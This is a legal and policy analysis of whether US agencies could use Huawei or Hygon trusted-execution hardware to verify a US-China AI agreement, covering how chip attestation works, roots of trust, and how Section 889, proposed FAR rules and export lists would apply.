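# Can US Agencies Legally Rely on Huawei or Hygon Hardware to Verify an AI Agreement?

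## Why an AI agreement might depend on Chinese hardware, and which US laws that engages

A verification regime is the set of procedures and equipment that states use to check that others are keeping an agreement. Nuclear arms control uses inspectors, seals and cameras, but an AI agreement would be harder to check by eye because most of what it might limit happens inside computers. Inspectors might need to know which program a data centre's chips are running, how large a training run was, or whether a model passed a test before release. One way to check could be to use processors that report what they are running in a form that someone in another country can verify. American and Chinese firms both design such processors. If the United States and China verify an AI agreement this way, some of the reports may well come from Chinese chips, and US law limits what American agencies and companies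 may do with those chips. Congress and the agencies wrote these limits with phone networks, espionage and supply chains in mind, so it is not obvious how far they apply to arms control.

### How a processor can vouch for what it is running

The relevant feature is the trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of a processor that runs code and holds data. It interests people who think about how rivals could check on each other because it is designed to stop even the machine's owner or operator from reading or altering what is inside. Ordinary processors had TEEs first, and Nvidia, the leading US designer of AI chips, extended the feature to AI chips in 2023, according to *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024).

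Suppose China has promised not to deploy a certain model until it passes an agreed safety test. China will not hand over the model, and the United States will not take a Chinese official's word for the score. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests TEEs for such cases, since they could run only code that both parties have approved, without giving either party the other's sensitive data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. Each side encrypts its contribution and releases it only to a specific program, whose code it has already read, on specific hardware. The hardware runs the program, and a digital signature confirms that the result came from that program. The UK AI Security Institute has already run a pilot of confidential safety evaluations with the AI company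 Anthropic and the organisation OpenMined.

The signature carries most of the weight, so it is worth seeing where it comes from.

When the program loads, the processor computes a hash of it, called the measurement. This is a short number that changes if even one character of the program changes. A useful measurement also covers what the program runs on, because tampered firmware could falsify everything above it. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) distinguishes four levels: the physical chip and its security engine, the firmware, the operating system, and the application. An inspector would learn very little about which safety test had run from a report that stopped at the firmware.

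The processor then puts the measurement, the test result and a random number that the checker has just sent into a report, and signs it with a private key held inside the chip. The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old report. The signed report is called an attestation, a statement from a processor about which code it is running that someone elsewhere can check.

A signature proves only that the holder of some key signed something. The checker also needs a reason to think that the key is stored in a real chip. The chip's vendor provides one by issuing a certificate, which is a signed message stating that the key belongs to a genuine processor of a given model. Usually a chain of certificates links the chip's key to a root key that the vendor guards.

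The checker can sit on another continent with an ordinary laptop. Write V for the vendor's public root key, C for the chip's public key and m for the measurement in the report. The checker confirms that

1. V validates the certificate (or the chain of certificates) for C;
2. C validates the signature on the report;
3. m equals the hash of the agreed program, which the checker computes from the code.

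The machine under inspection sends C, the certificates and the report. The checker computes the hash itself. Only V comes from outside the exchange, and the checker has to accept it before starting. Accepting V means trusting that the vendor certifies only genuine chips, and that those chips behave as the vendor's documents describe. Trust in every attestation ultimately depends on a key and hardware, normally the vendor's, which are called the root of trust.

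If the vendor, or a government pressuring it, issued one extra certificate for a key stored in a file on an ordinary computer, anyone with the file could sign a report with the right measurement and any test score they liked. The report would pass all three checks. A thief who extracted the key from one genuine chip could do the same on a smaller scale, and Scher and Thiergart treat this as the main security problem for chips that attest to their own location. Vendors also have a less visible form of control, since they normally approve the system software that a chip can start. Baker and colleagues think it may be feasible to transfer that approval to the verifying state, though the vendor would still have designed the circuits.

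Honest vendors also make mistakes. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities that researchers found in 2024 in the confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies of Intel and its rival AMD.

### Why each state would want its own root of trust

If every attestation in a US-China regime rested on the keys of Nvidia, Intel or AMD, China would in effect be relying on companies subject to American law to find out whether the United States was cheating. The United States would face the same problem if the root key were Huawei's. Baker and colleagues list untrusted supply chains among the inherent difficulties of verification by chip, and they say the difficulty is greatest for US-China verification. A state would worry about secrecy as much as about honest reporting, because the machine doing the checking may hold its most valuable model, and a hidden flaw could leak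 it.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) think it would be extremely difficult to find or create a neutral party that all the major powers would trust, though this would be the obvious remedy. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, they instead propose an open-source "guarantee processor", sealed with the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure, with a supply chain monitored to every party's satisfaction. If such a device were ready, much of the legal trouble over Huawei and Hygon might go away, because nobody would need to rely on either firm's key. But Petrie and colleagues list technical problems still to be solved, and expect that early versions may have to compromise on security.

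There are several ways the United States could come to rely on Chinese-rooted hardware, meaning hardware whose attestations rest on a Chinese vendor's root of trust. The most obvious is that the chips are already installed. A Chinese data centre full of Huawei processors can produce only Huawei attestations, and replacing hardware on a large scale is expensive. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million Nvidia H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

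An agreement might also put Chinese hardware in American data centres. Baker and colleagues describe "trusted clusters", small sets of machines that the verifying state supplies and secures while the inspected state controls what information leaves the room. If the United States were the verifier, the cluster would hold American-approved machines. But an agreement between equals would presumably let China verify too, and China would then want to choose the machines that analyse American workloads, quite possibly on American soil.

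The two states might also run the same check on two machines, one from each side's vendors, and accept the result only if both attestations agree. This seems the natural compromise. A false result would get through only if both roots of trust failed, so the pair is at least as reliable as the better machine. But both machines have to hold the confidential model, and a leak from either would expose it, so the pair keeps the model only as secret as the worse machine does. Negotiators who chose this arrangement would have to manage the risk of leaks, perhaps by physically restricting what each machine can transmit.

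Verification would not necessarily require Chinese hardware. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, only one of which uses security features built into the AI chips. Two others use separate devices, and three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They expect the hardware layers to remain open to circumvention until substantial further research is done. A regime could start with the layers that depend on people and add processors later, which would also postpone the legal questions.

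### Where the US-China talks stand

No agreement between the United States and China provides for verification of this kind, but detailed proposals exist. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted an international agreement under which a coalition led by the two countries would restrict the scale of AI training. Neither government has adopted the draft, which makes verification a key part of the agreement because the parties do not trust each other.

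The US and Chinese governments have a dialogue on AI that grew out of the May 2026 summit in Beijing between Presidents Trump and Xi, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, which lists verification among the concerns that could unsettle the talks. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the discussion did not cover chip export controls. Any plan for Chinese secure processors would eventually run into those controls. Within a week, both governments had announced the dialogue and an incident channel. ChinaTechNews.com (2026), in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, quoted closely matching announcements that the countries will "exchange views on risks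 and benefits" of the technology, which the White House calls "super intelligence" and Beijing calls AI. Neither quoted passage mentions verification.

Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that Bessent had announced by 11 November that the dialogue was under way. After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work in practice. The promise would also be very hard to check with a processor.

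Researchers from the two countries are somewhat ahead of their governments on verification. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026) examines how to turn goals for governing AI into concrete claims that the other side can check. It concludes that finding practical arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research and testing, as well as talks with public authorities and industry. The legal question is therefore a planning question for now, but it is worth asking early because amending a statute can take longer than building a prototype.

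### The hardware: Huawei and Hygon

Huawei is best known abroad for telephone networks, which explains much of the US law aimed at it, but this report concerns its computers. Huawei designs Kunpeng processors for servers and Ascend chips for AI. In a September 2025 speech, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025) announced the Kunpeng 950 for early 2026 as the first Kunpeng data-centre processor with confidential computing, the industry's name for computing inside TEEs. *Ascend-CC* (2024) presents a research design for confidential computing on Ascend chips. Tests with large language models on a card carrying the older Ascend 910A showed little loss of speed and required no changes to the AI software, but a design tested on an old chip is some way short of a feature that a treaty could rely on. Huawei offers its newer machines outside China, and in March 2026 it presented large systems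 from its Atlas (Ascend) and TaiShan (Kunpeng) lines to the global market in Barcelona (Huawei, 2026).

The origin of the parts also matters, because one US ban depends on who made the chip, whatever brand the product carries. The research organisation Epoch AI expects the current Ascend 950 to depend much more heavily than its predecessor on SMIC, China's leading chip foundry, and thinks that some versions carry memory from the Chinese manufacturer CXMT. A teardown that Epoch AI cites found that the previous flagship, the Ascend 910C, contained processor dies from TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korea. US law could therefore treat two Huawei cards in the same rack differently.

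Hygon makes x86 server processors, the same family as Intel's and AMD's, and developed them with AMD. *Hygon's 128-Core & 512-Thread C86 CPU Targets Intel Xeon* (Mujtaba, 2026) describes its latest processors and the data-centre GPUs it sells beside them. A virtual machine is a software imitation of a whole computer, and one server can run many of them. Hygon's processors can encrypt each virtual machine's memory so that whoever operates the server cannot read it. AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization, the example used in *Towards Trust Proof for Secure Confidential Virtual Machines* (2024), works similarly. In a test like the one imagined above, Hygon's server would run the agreed program in an encrypted virtual machine, and the attestation would rely on Hygon's key.

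Ownership matters more for Hygon than for Huawei because Congress named Huawei, but not Hygon, in the purchasing ban. Hygon is listed in Shanghai. Its largest shareholder is the server maker Sugon, which held 27.96% as of June 2025 according to Zhang (2025). Sugon and state-owned investors together hold nearly 45%, according to Caixin Global's *State-backed chip and server firms to merge amid self-reliance drive* (2025). The law firm Thompson Hine called Sugon the majority owner in 2019, when Washington put Hygon and Sugon under export restrictions, but the 2025 figure is well short of a majority and is safer to use. Hygon planned to absorb Sugon but dropped the $16 billion deal, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese chip heavyweight abandons acquisition of server firm* (2025), so the two remain separate companies under any rule that depends on who controls whom.

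Congress named five companies in Section 889: Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua. Hytera Communications, which makes two-way radios, is a different company from Hygon. US documents also spell Hygon in other ways. Winston & Strawn's *Five Chinese entities involved with supercomputers placed on Entity List* (2019) shows that the 2019 export listing spells it "Higon" and includes two related companies under the name "Chengdu Haiguang". Searching a US list only for "Hygon" may therefore miss relevant entries.

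### Which acts the US rules control

Each of the relevant US rules controls a particular act by particular people, so the question of whether Huawei hardware is "banned" in the United States has no single answer. For example, a private firm might lawfully own a server that an agency may not buy, and Americans can in some cases buy from a firm to which they may not export. The table sorts the main rules by act.

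| Act | Main rules | Whom they bind | An example from a verification regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying | Section 889, Part A; Section 5949, from 23 December 2027; FASCSA orders; the 1260H list, for the Defense Department | Federal agencies, and contractors through their contracts | An agency orders a Huawei server for an inspection site |
| Contracting with users | Section 889, Part B | Federal agencies choosing contractors | An agency hires a cloud company that uses Huawei equipment |
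| Importing and marketing | The Covered List and the equipment rules tied to it | Manufacturers, importers and sellers | A vendor ships a Kunpeng server to a US data centre |
| Transacting | ICTS rules | People and companies under US jurisdiction | A US AI developer installs a Hygon machine and takes its software updates |
| Exporting | The Entity List | Anyone sending items subject to US export rules | A US laboratory sends Hygon software for a joint test |

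Section 889 of the 2019 National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly defense statute, covers certain Chinese telecommunications and video equipment. Part A limits what an agency may procure or obtain, and Part B limits contracts with any entity that uses the covered equipment. Section 5949 of the 2023 defense act covers products containing chips from the Chinese makers SMIC, CXMT or YMTC. A FASCSA order, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, excludes a named supplier or product from agency purchases or systems. The 1260H list is the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) keeps the Covered List of communications equipment and services that pose an unacceptable national security risk. The ICTS rules let the Commerce Department review and block technology transactions linked to foreign adversaries. Commerce also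 keeps the Entity List of foreign parties to whom exports of US-controlled items need a license.

The Entity List causes the most confusion because, unlike the other laws, it restricts exports to the listed firm. It does not forbid anyone to buy the firm's products. Commerce added Huawei on 16 May 2019 and announced Hygon's listing on 21 June. As Thompson Hine explains for the June additions, a licence is required to export, re-export or transfer to a listed firm anything subject to the export regulations. A verification project could trigger this requirement immediately, since joint testing involves sending the vendor software, specifications and perhaps a report of a flaw.

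None of the rows clearly covers an official in Washington who checks a signature made by a machine in Guizhou. The official has not bought or imported anything, and does not appear to have exported anything. It is much less clear whether this counts as relying on the hardware in a legal sense than it is when an agency buys the server.

The rules also differ in who made them, and so in who can change them. Congress wrote the Section 889 ban into statute, and the executive branch added it to the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for purchases by US executive agencies. The FAR supplies a standard clause that contracting officers put into contracts, and a company that signs is contractually bound by it. An engineer at a contractor may know the ban only as a contract clause, but contracting officers cannot negotiate it away because the statute requires it.

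An agency can change a list without going back to Congress. In a single rule that took effect on 12 September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), the Commerce Department office in charge of export controls, listed 23 entities under China alone, on the ground that they were acting against US national security or foreign policy interests. A listing's effect on a company depends on which statutes and regulations refer to that list. Lists can also draw on other restrictions. The Covered List, for example, includes equipment that Section 889 already covers.

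Undoing one restriction may leave the others in place. Commerce could take Huawei off the Entity List by issuing another rule, but Section 889 would still cover Huawei because Congress named the company in the statute. The ICTS rules are based on Executive Order 13873 of May 2019, which a president can amend. Where Congress imposed the ban, officials can make only the exceptions Congress allowed, usually through a waiver. A waiver is a decision by a named official, under a power in the statute or rule, that the ban will not apply in a given case.

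## Section 889: does the ban on Huawei telecommunications equipment cover a secure processor?

Congress passed Section 889 in August 2018, when concerns about Huawei were mainly about phone networks. Most of the section is easy to apply to a Huawei server that an agency wants for verification. The agency has to obey it, buying the server counts, and the processor is not a minor part, because the whole check depends on its signature. But Congress banned Huawei's "telecommunications equipment" without defining the phrase. It clearly covers a switch that directs traffic on a phone network, but it may not cover a processor that runs a safety test and signs the result. If it doesn't, Section 889 does not apply to the processor, even though Huawei made it.

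### What Part A and Part B forbid

Both parts apply to "the head of an executive agency". Executive agencies include the State, Defense and Energy Departments and the intelligence agencies, which would likely be the American operators of a verification regime. The ban does not apply to Congress, the courts or private companies, except for companies that do business with the government, which are covered through a contract clause, *Prohibition on Contracting for Certain Telecommunications and Video Surveillance Services or Equipment* (2021).

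Under Part A, which took effect on 13 August 2019, an agency may not "procure or obtain" any equipment, system or service that uses covered equipment in an important role. To procure is to buy or lease, and "obtain" presumably adds something, since courts try to give every word in a statute a purpose. In ordinary speech, obtaining can include receiving a gift or a loan. The opposing argument is that the whole passage is about contracts, because Congress also forbade extending or renewing "a contract to procure or obtain", and the FAR Council, the four agencies and offices that write the FAR together, put the ban into a rulebook about purchases. That rulebook would not govern a server that Beijing lent, but the statute might, and a cautious agency lawyer would assume that it does.

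Part B took effect a year later and is broader. It bars agencies from contracting with an entity that uses such equipment, even if the use is unrelated to the government's work. The interim rule that added Part B to the FAR, published in the Federal Register as *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2020), applied it even to micro-purchases, the small purchases exempt from most procurement formalities. A bidder must make a "reasonable inquiry" into what it uses, which requires checking information it already has but not conducting an audit.

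Part A applies to subcontractors at every tier, but Part B binds only the prime contractor, because the agency has no contract with the subcontractors. In 2020 the FAR Council was considering extending Part B to a contractor's parents, subsidiaries and affiliates in the United States, but neither the current clause nor the Council's 2026 proposal does so. A contractor's sister company can therefore use Huawei equipment without putting the contractor in breach of the clause.

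Part B depends on the word "use", which nobody has properly defined. Covington's *U.S. Government Releases Awaited* (2020) noted that the interim rule left parts of its meaning unclear. A proposed rule, the FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026), lists five activities that are not "individually" use under Part B: commercial sales, maintenance, testing services, warranty services, and an employee's use of personal equipment. Cassidy, Fein and colleagues call this a limited clarification in *Proposed FAR Part 40 Rule* (2026). Testing matters most here, because under the proposal an American laboratory could probably attack a Huawei TEE to look for flaws without putting its federal contracts at risk. Running an agreed safety test on a Huawei machine is different, since the laboratory would then be using the machine to test something else. The word "individually" also leaves open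 whether two or three of these activities together might amount to use.

Neither part forbids an agency to keep using equipment it already has, even though Congress headed the subsection as a prohibition on "use or procurement". Part A controls how the agency gets equipment, and Part B controls whom it hires.

A separate subsection, which took effect in August 2020, bars agencies from spending grant or loan money to procure or obtain the equipment that Part A describes. The FAR Council left this out of its 2020 rule because the government handles grants under other regulations. The subsection restricts only what the grant or loan money buys, and it has no equivalent of Part B. If a Huawei server is covered, a university that wanted to study its attestations could not buy one with a federal research grant, but it could buy one with its own funds and keep the grant. This may matter quite a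 lot, because universities are a natural place for early research on Chinese TEEs.

### When a processor is an important enough part

Part A of the ban applies when an agency procures equipment, a system or a service that "uses" covered equipment. The covered equipment must be either a "substantial or essential component" of a system or "critical technology" within it.

Under the current clause, a component is substantial or essential if it is necessary for the proper function or performance of the equipment, system or service. A root of trust easily meets this definition, because without the key and the hardware that holds it, the system can't produce a report that anyone abroad has reason to believe. Pairing a Chinese machine with an American one would not change this if the regime accepts a result only when both attestations agree, because it would then need both machines.

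The FAR Council would add that a component used only for an ancillary function is not substantial or essential. To satisfy American lawyers, a negotiator might therefore describe the Chinese machine as a courtesy, whose answer is recorded but never relied on. China would be unlikely to accept that description, since it would presumably want its machine in the regime so that the machine's answer counts.

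The FAR Council took its current definition of "critical technology" from a 2018 law on foreign investment, and it consists of references to export-control lists. It covers munitions, nuclear equipment, dangerous pathogens, and various items on the Commerce Control List, including those controlled for regional stability. The Commerce Department controls the fastest AI chips partly for that reason, and the list describes chips by their performance. A fast Huawei accelerator could therefore qualify because of its speed, even if it did something trivial in the system.

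The 2026 proposal would replace the lists with a functional test, defining critical technology as technology without which a system "cannot adequately operate or function". *FAR Council Proposes Consolidated Part 40 Framework for Security and Supply Chain* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, describes this as significantly different from the present definition. It would change little for verification hardware, because the new test is close to the existing one for essential components, and a processor that signs the regime's reports would meet both.

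### The four kinds of covered equipment

The statute and the current clause list four kinds of covered equipment and services:

1. telecommunications equipment produced by Huawei or ZTE, or by their subsidiaries and affiliates;
2. video surveillance and telecommunications equipment produced by Hytera, Hikvision or Dahua, or by their subsidiaries and affiliates, when it serves public safety, the security of government facilities, the surveillance of critical infrastructure or another national security purpose;
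3. telecommunications or video surveillance services that any of these companies provide, or that use their equipment;
4. telecommunications or video surveillance equipment or services from any other entity that the Secretary of Defense reasonably believes to be owned or controlled by the Chinese government, or "otherwise connected to" it.

The condition about purpose applies only to Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua. It would matter if inspectors wanted to use Hikvision cameras at a data centre, though arms control surely counts as a national security purpose. The ban on Huawei telecommunications equipment applies whatever the purpose, so an agency can't avoid it by explaining that it wants the equipment for a treaty.

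A Huawei service that checks certificates online, or a testing service that runs on Huawei machines in China, could also fall under the ban, even if no hardware reaches the United States. This would again depend on whether the service counts as telecommunications.

Huawei challenged its inclusion on the list in federal court in Texas in March 2019, arguing mainly that Section 889 is a bill of attainder, a law that singles out a person or group and punishes them without a trial. The US Constitution forbids such laws. Congress had named Huawei, and there had been no trial, so the case depended on whether the ban was a punishment.

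Courts use three tests to decide whether a law is a punishment. They compare it with historical punishments such as banishment or exclusion from a profession, ask whether it reasonably serves another purpose, and look for evidence that legislators intended to punish. Huawei argued that Congress had branded it as disloyal and shut it out of a large part of its business, and pointed to hostile remarks by individual members. Judge Amos Mazzant rejected the challenge on 18 February 2020. He reasoned that Congress had decided how the government would spend its own money, and that Huawei remained free to sell to everyone else. He also found that protecting government networks from foreign intrusion was a legitimate aim, and that the remarks of a few legislators did not prove that Congress as a whole wanted to punish. He followed the reasoning of a federal appeals court that upheld a similar ban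 on the Russian software company Kaspersky Lab in 2018. Huawei's due process and separation of powers claims also failed.

An agency therefore has no good reason to hope that the courts will remove the ban. The ruling did not settle what "telecommunications equipment" means, and whether the ban covers a secure processor depends on that definition.

### Is a server "telecommunications equipment"?

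The argument against coverage starts from the ordinary meaning of the word. Telecommunication means sending information over a distance, while a processor mainly computes. The Communications Act, the basic US telecommunications statute, defines telecommunications equipment more narrowly, as what a carrier uses to provide telecommunications services, excluding equipment on the customer's premises. A Huawei server in a government laboratory would fall well outside that definition.

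However, borrowing the Communications Act definition would also exempt the router in an agency's own office from the ban, since that router is not a carrier's equipment. It is hard to believe that Congress meant to let agencies keep buying Huawei routers. Section 889 also does not mention the Communications Act, although Congress could easily have included a reference to it.

Other laws that Congress passed around the same time are better evidence. In December 2017 it barred agencies from using any hardware, software or services from Kaspersky Lab. In December 2018, four months after Section 889, it passed the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which has a list of "covered articles". *FAR Overhaul*, a model text for part of the FAR, reproduces that list, which has one entry for information technology, including computers, and a separate entry for telecommunications equipment as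 the Communications Act defines it. Congress evidently knew how to ban everything a company makes and how to name computers, but it did neither in Section 889. The FAR also lists computers and telecommunications equipment as separate examples in its definition of information and communication technology. In the Defense Department's supplement to the FAR, *Subpart 239.74* classes telecommunications services as information technology, but this does not make every computer telecommunications equipment.

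The argument for coverage is based on how servers work and what Congress feared. Servers send, receive and can forward data through network ports, and phone companies now run much of their networks as software on fairly ordinary servers. Excluding all servers from "telecommunications equipment" would therefore exclude machines that do the work of a telephone exchange. If coverage depended on a server's location, the same Huawei machine would be banned in an exchange but allowed in a laboratory, which would be odd for a security law. The FAR Council justified Part B in the Federal Register partly by the risk that someone would extract sensitive data from contractors' systems, and a compromised server creates that risk at least as much as a compromised switch does.

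Both sides can cite the statute's exception for telecommunications equipment that cannot route traffic or permit visibility into user data. One side can argue that the exception would be pointless unless "telecommunications equipment" included much more than routers and switches. The other can reply that antennas, cables and amplifiers are enough to explain it, and nobody would call those computers. The second argument seems better, but it doesn't settle whether the ban covers a secure processor.

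Hytera, which has a stake in how broadly the ban is read, points out that the FCC refused to treat its Covered List as including everything the named companies make. That list draws on Section 889, so the decision gives some support to a narrow reading of the ban, though the FCC was applying a different statute.

Day-to-day practice, however, favors a broader reading of the ban. Under the procedures in *FAR Overhaul*, the government records these prohibitions in the System for Award Management (SAM), its database of contractors. The procedures describe bans on purchasing "equipment, systems, or services" from the named companies, without the word "telecommunications". A contracting officer who finds an exclusion for Huawei is unlikely to examine whether it covers only telecommunications equipment. A contractor has even less reason to test the point, since a false statement to the government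 about Huawei equipment could cost it far more than a different server.

As the law stands, the case against coverage looks stronger than the case for it when an agency buys a bare processor or an accelerator card. For a complete server, the two look about even. The ban applies more clearly to large AI systems, because Huawei sells its accelerators in racks connected by its own network switches. The switches are much more clearly telecommunications equipment, and the rack does not work without them. An agency that bought the rack would breach Part A because of the switches, even if every processor in it was outside the ban. An agency relying on the narrow reading would therefore need to buy Huawei processors without Huawei's networking equipment.

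### What the 2026 proposal would change

The FAR Council did not define the phrase in its 2019 interim rule for Part A or its 2020 interim rule for Part B. The 2020 rule added definitions of backhaul, roaming, interconnection arrangements and reasonable inquiry, but left the definition of covered equipment unchanged. The Council never finalized either rule.

In 2025 the government began a general rewrite of the FAR with model class deviations, texts that agencies can adopt in place of the existing FAR until formal rules follow. *FAR Overhaul*, the model for Part 40 on information and supply chain security, repeats the four kinds of covered equipment and still does not define "telecommunications equipment". The Defense Department has its own version. Its revision, *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (Tenaglia, 2026), implements Part A together with a 2017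 law on telecommunications equipment in nuclear deterrence and homeland defense missions. That law also names Huawei, so a verification project tied to nuclear command systems might have to satisfy both laws.

The FAR Council proposed a definition of telecommunications equipment on 23 June 2026, in FAR Case 2026-001. The definition would cover equipment used to produce, transmit, emit, receive or store signals, writing, images, sounds or "intelligence of any nature", by wire, radio or any other electronic means. In communications law, "intelligence" has long meant the content of a message.

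The Council describes its new definitions as aligned with the Defense Department's definition of telecommunications in *Subpart 239.74*. The Defense Department's definition covers transmission, emission and reception. The Council has added producing and storing, which matter for a secure processor. Servers, accelerator memory, laptops and memory cards all store writing and images electronically, so the proposal, read literally, would classify nearly every computer as telecommunications equipment.

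The table compares how much Huawei hardware each rival definition would cover, leaving aside any exceptions. The middle column is a judgement about an undefined term.

| Huawei hardware | Communications Act definition | Section 889 as it stands | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network switch | Only if a carrier uses it to provide service | Yes | Yes |
| Server with network ports | Only if a carrier uses it to provide service | Open to argument | Yes |
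| AI accelerator card, without networking equipment | Very unlikely | Probably not | Probably |
| Offline device that only signs | No | Probably not | Probably, since it produces and stores data |

The proposal could be read more narrowly, but a contractor would take a considerable risk by relying on that reading. One could argue that "store" should cover only storage connected with sending something, such as voicemail equipment, because the listed means, from wire and cable through satellites to lasers, are ways of carrying a message. However, the list ends with "any other electronic" means, which weakens this argument.

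The proposal would also define who "produced" a piece of equipment. Huawei would count as the producer if it manufactured, designed or developed the equipment, or licensed intellectual property for it. The current text leaves some room to argue that a chip which Huawei designs and another company fabricates was produced by the fabricator. The proposal would rule out that argument, and it would also cover servers that other Chinese companies build around Huawei's Kunpeng processors. The FCC (2025) had already clarified "produced by" in its own equipment rules.

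If American and Chinese engineers jointly designed a neutral verification chip to avoid depending on Huawei, the chip might still count as Huawei's under the proposed wording if Huawei licensed one block of circuitry to the project. The wording is awkward and does not specify how much licensed property is needed, so it could be read another way. Anyone designing a joint chip would be wise to keep Huawei's property out of it, or to get this question settled first.

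The FAR Council's definition can't change what Congress enacted. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means and need not defer to an agency's reading. A court could conclude that Congress meant only network equipment and that the Council's definition is too broad. Until then, the definition would still have practical force, because contracting officers follow the FAR and a company that signs the clause promises to comply with its definition. The Council might also defend a wider ban on other grounds, because the executive order behind the FAR rewrite allows provisions that protect national security even where no statute requires them. But the Council has presented this definition as an implementation of Section 889, which makes that defense harder.

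The proposal is not yet law. General comments closed on 23 July 2026. The FAR Council's separate notice, *Information Collection; Paperwork Reduction Act Changes in FAR Case 2026-001* (2026), accepted comments on the paperwork until 24 August and described the changes as taking effect "if finalized". PolicyRisk's *Revolutionary Trilogy Continues With FAR Simplification* (2026) still listed the document as a proposed rule in the autumn, when a companion proposal was open for comment until 19 October. Until a final rule is issued, contracts will contain either the existing clause or an agency's deviation, and neither defines the phrase. An agency planning a multi-year verification project should probably assume the wider definition, though the Council could still narrow it.

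### The two exceptions

Congress wrote two exceptions into Section 889. Unlike waivers, they apply automatically.

One exception covers services that connect to someone else's network. The statute gives three examples: backhaul, which joins the edges of a network to its core; roaming, which lets a phone use another company's network; and interconnection arrangements. Congress evidently wanted American phone companies to be able to carry calls to countries whose networks contain Huawei equipment. The current clause defines interconnection arrangements fairly broadly, to include the physical connection of networks for "sharing data and other information resources". A contractor that ran a checking service in Virginia and collected attestations over a link to a Chinese data centre might well qualify. The current clause protects contractors that provide such a connecting service to the government,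 and the 2026 proposal would also protect contractors that use one. Under either version, the exception covers the connecting service and would not allow the agency to buy the Huawei machine at the other end.

The exception for equipment that cannot "route or redirect user data traffic" or "permit visibility into user data or packets that it handles" looks more promising for a secure processor, because a TEE is designed to stop people seeing what is inside it. The natural reading of the statute exempts equipment only if it can do neither, as in the phrase "cannot read or write".

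A complete server does not qualify for Section 889's exception for equipment that "cannot route or redirect user data traffic", because with ordinary software and two network ports it can forward traffic like a router. Disabling the ports in software would be a weak answer, because "cannot" suggests a limit of the equipment itself and the owner could reverse the setting. An accelerator card has a better claim to the exception, at least if it communicates only with its host server. In large systems, though, accelerators exchange data across a dedicated network, and some of that network's hardware is on the card.

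V is harder to judge. An enclave, the protected area inside a TEE, might hold the weights of an American company's model. The weights would arrive encrypted, and the processor would decrypt them inside the enclave, where the operator could not see them. A lawyer for the project could argue that the equipment does not permit visibility into the data because it is designed to prevent it. The lawyer could add that model weights are not "user data" as a phone company would understand the term.

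The processor has to work on the weights in readable form, so whether anyone can get at them depends on the circuits, the firmware and the vendor's keys. If Huawei could approve altered firmware that copied the weights out, the equipment could permit visibility, regardless of what Huawei promised in the manual. An agency would have to trust Huawei to show that the exception applied, and Congress passed Section 889 because it did not trust Huawei. Independent control of the firmware, or a physical limit on what data leaves the room, would strengthen the agency's argument. But it would still only show that the installation as a whole prevents visibility, while the statute refers to what the equipment itself cannot do. An enclave holding model weights therefore seems a poor fit for the exception.

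An offline signing device is a much better candidate for the exception. It is a small box with no network connection. An operator gives it the hash of a report, it signs the hash with a key that never leaves the box, and the operator carries the signature away. The box routes nothing and handles no model weights or readable report, and nobody can recover a long, unpredictable document from a good hash. If the device counts as telecommunications equipment at all, it probably qualifies for the exception.

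An offline signer proves very little, because it will sign any hash the operator supplies. Its signature shows that somebody used the device, but not what ran on another machine. A useful attestation comes from hardware that measured the program itself, which must be close to the program and its data. The more a device can attest to, therefore, the harder it is to fit within the exception. An offline signer might still have a modest role, such as confirming that a Chinese inspector approved a particular log on a particular day.

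The FAR Council proposes to reword this exception too, in a way that could change the outcome. Its clause would exempt equipment that lacks the capability to route or redirect traffic "or cannot permit visibility" into data. Read literally, this would exempt equipment that lacks either capability. An accelerator card that cannot route traffic would be exempt even if it exposed every model weight it held. The Council also explains visibility as "access to content in a comprehensible form", which would make it easier for equipment that handles only encrypted data or hashes to qualify.

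The Council probably did not mean to create so large a loophole. It describes the change as adding clarity, and a regulation cannot permit a purchase that the statute forbids. Still, the proposal would bring nearly every computer into the definition, while the exception, read literally, could exempt many of them. The Council may notice this before it issues the final rule. Until then, a project that relied on the new "or" would be relying on what may be a drafting error.

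### Hygon and the Defense Secretary's power to add companies

Congress did not name Hygon in Section 889, so the ban can cover its processors only if the Secretary of Defense adds the company. To do that, the Secretary must consult the Director of National Intelligence or the Director of the FBI, and must reasonably believe that Hygon is owned by, controlled by, or otherwise connected to the Chinese government. No such finding appears to have been published. Under *FAR Overhaul*, the Defense Department records the companies it adds in SAM, so an agency should search there for Hygon, including other spellings of its name, before any purchase.

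A company's listing elsewhere does not replace the finding that Section 889 requires. The Commerce Department put Hygon on the Entity List under export law, using a different test, and the 1260H list is based on a separate statute. Officials could still use the same evidence for several lists.

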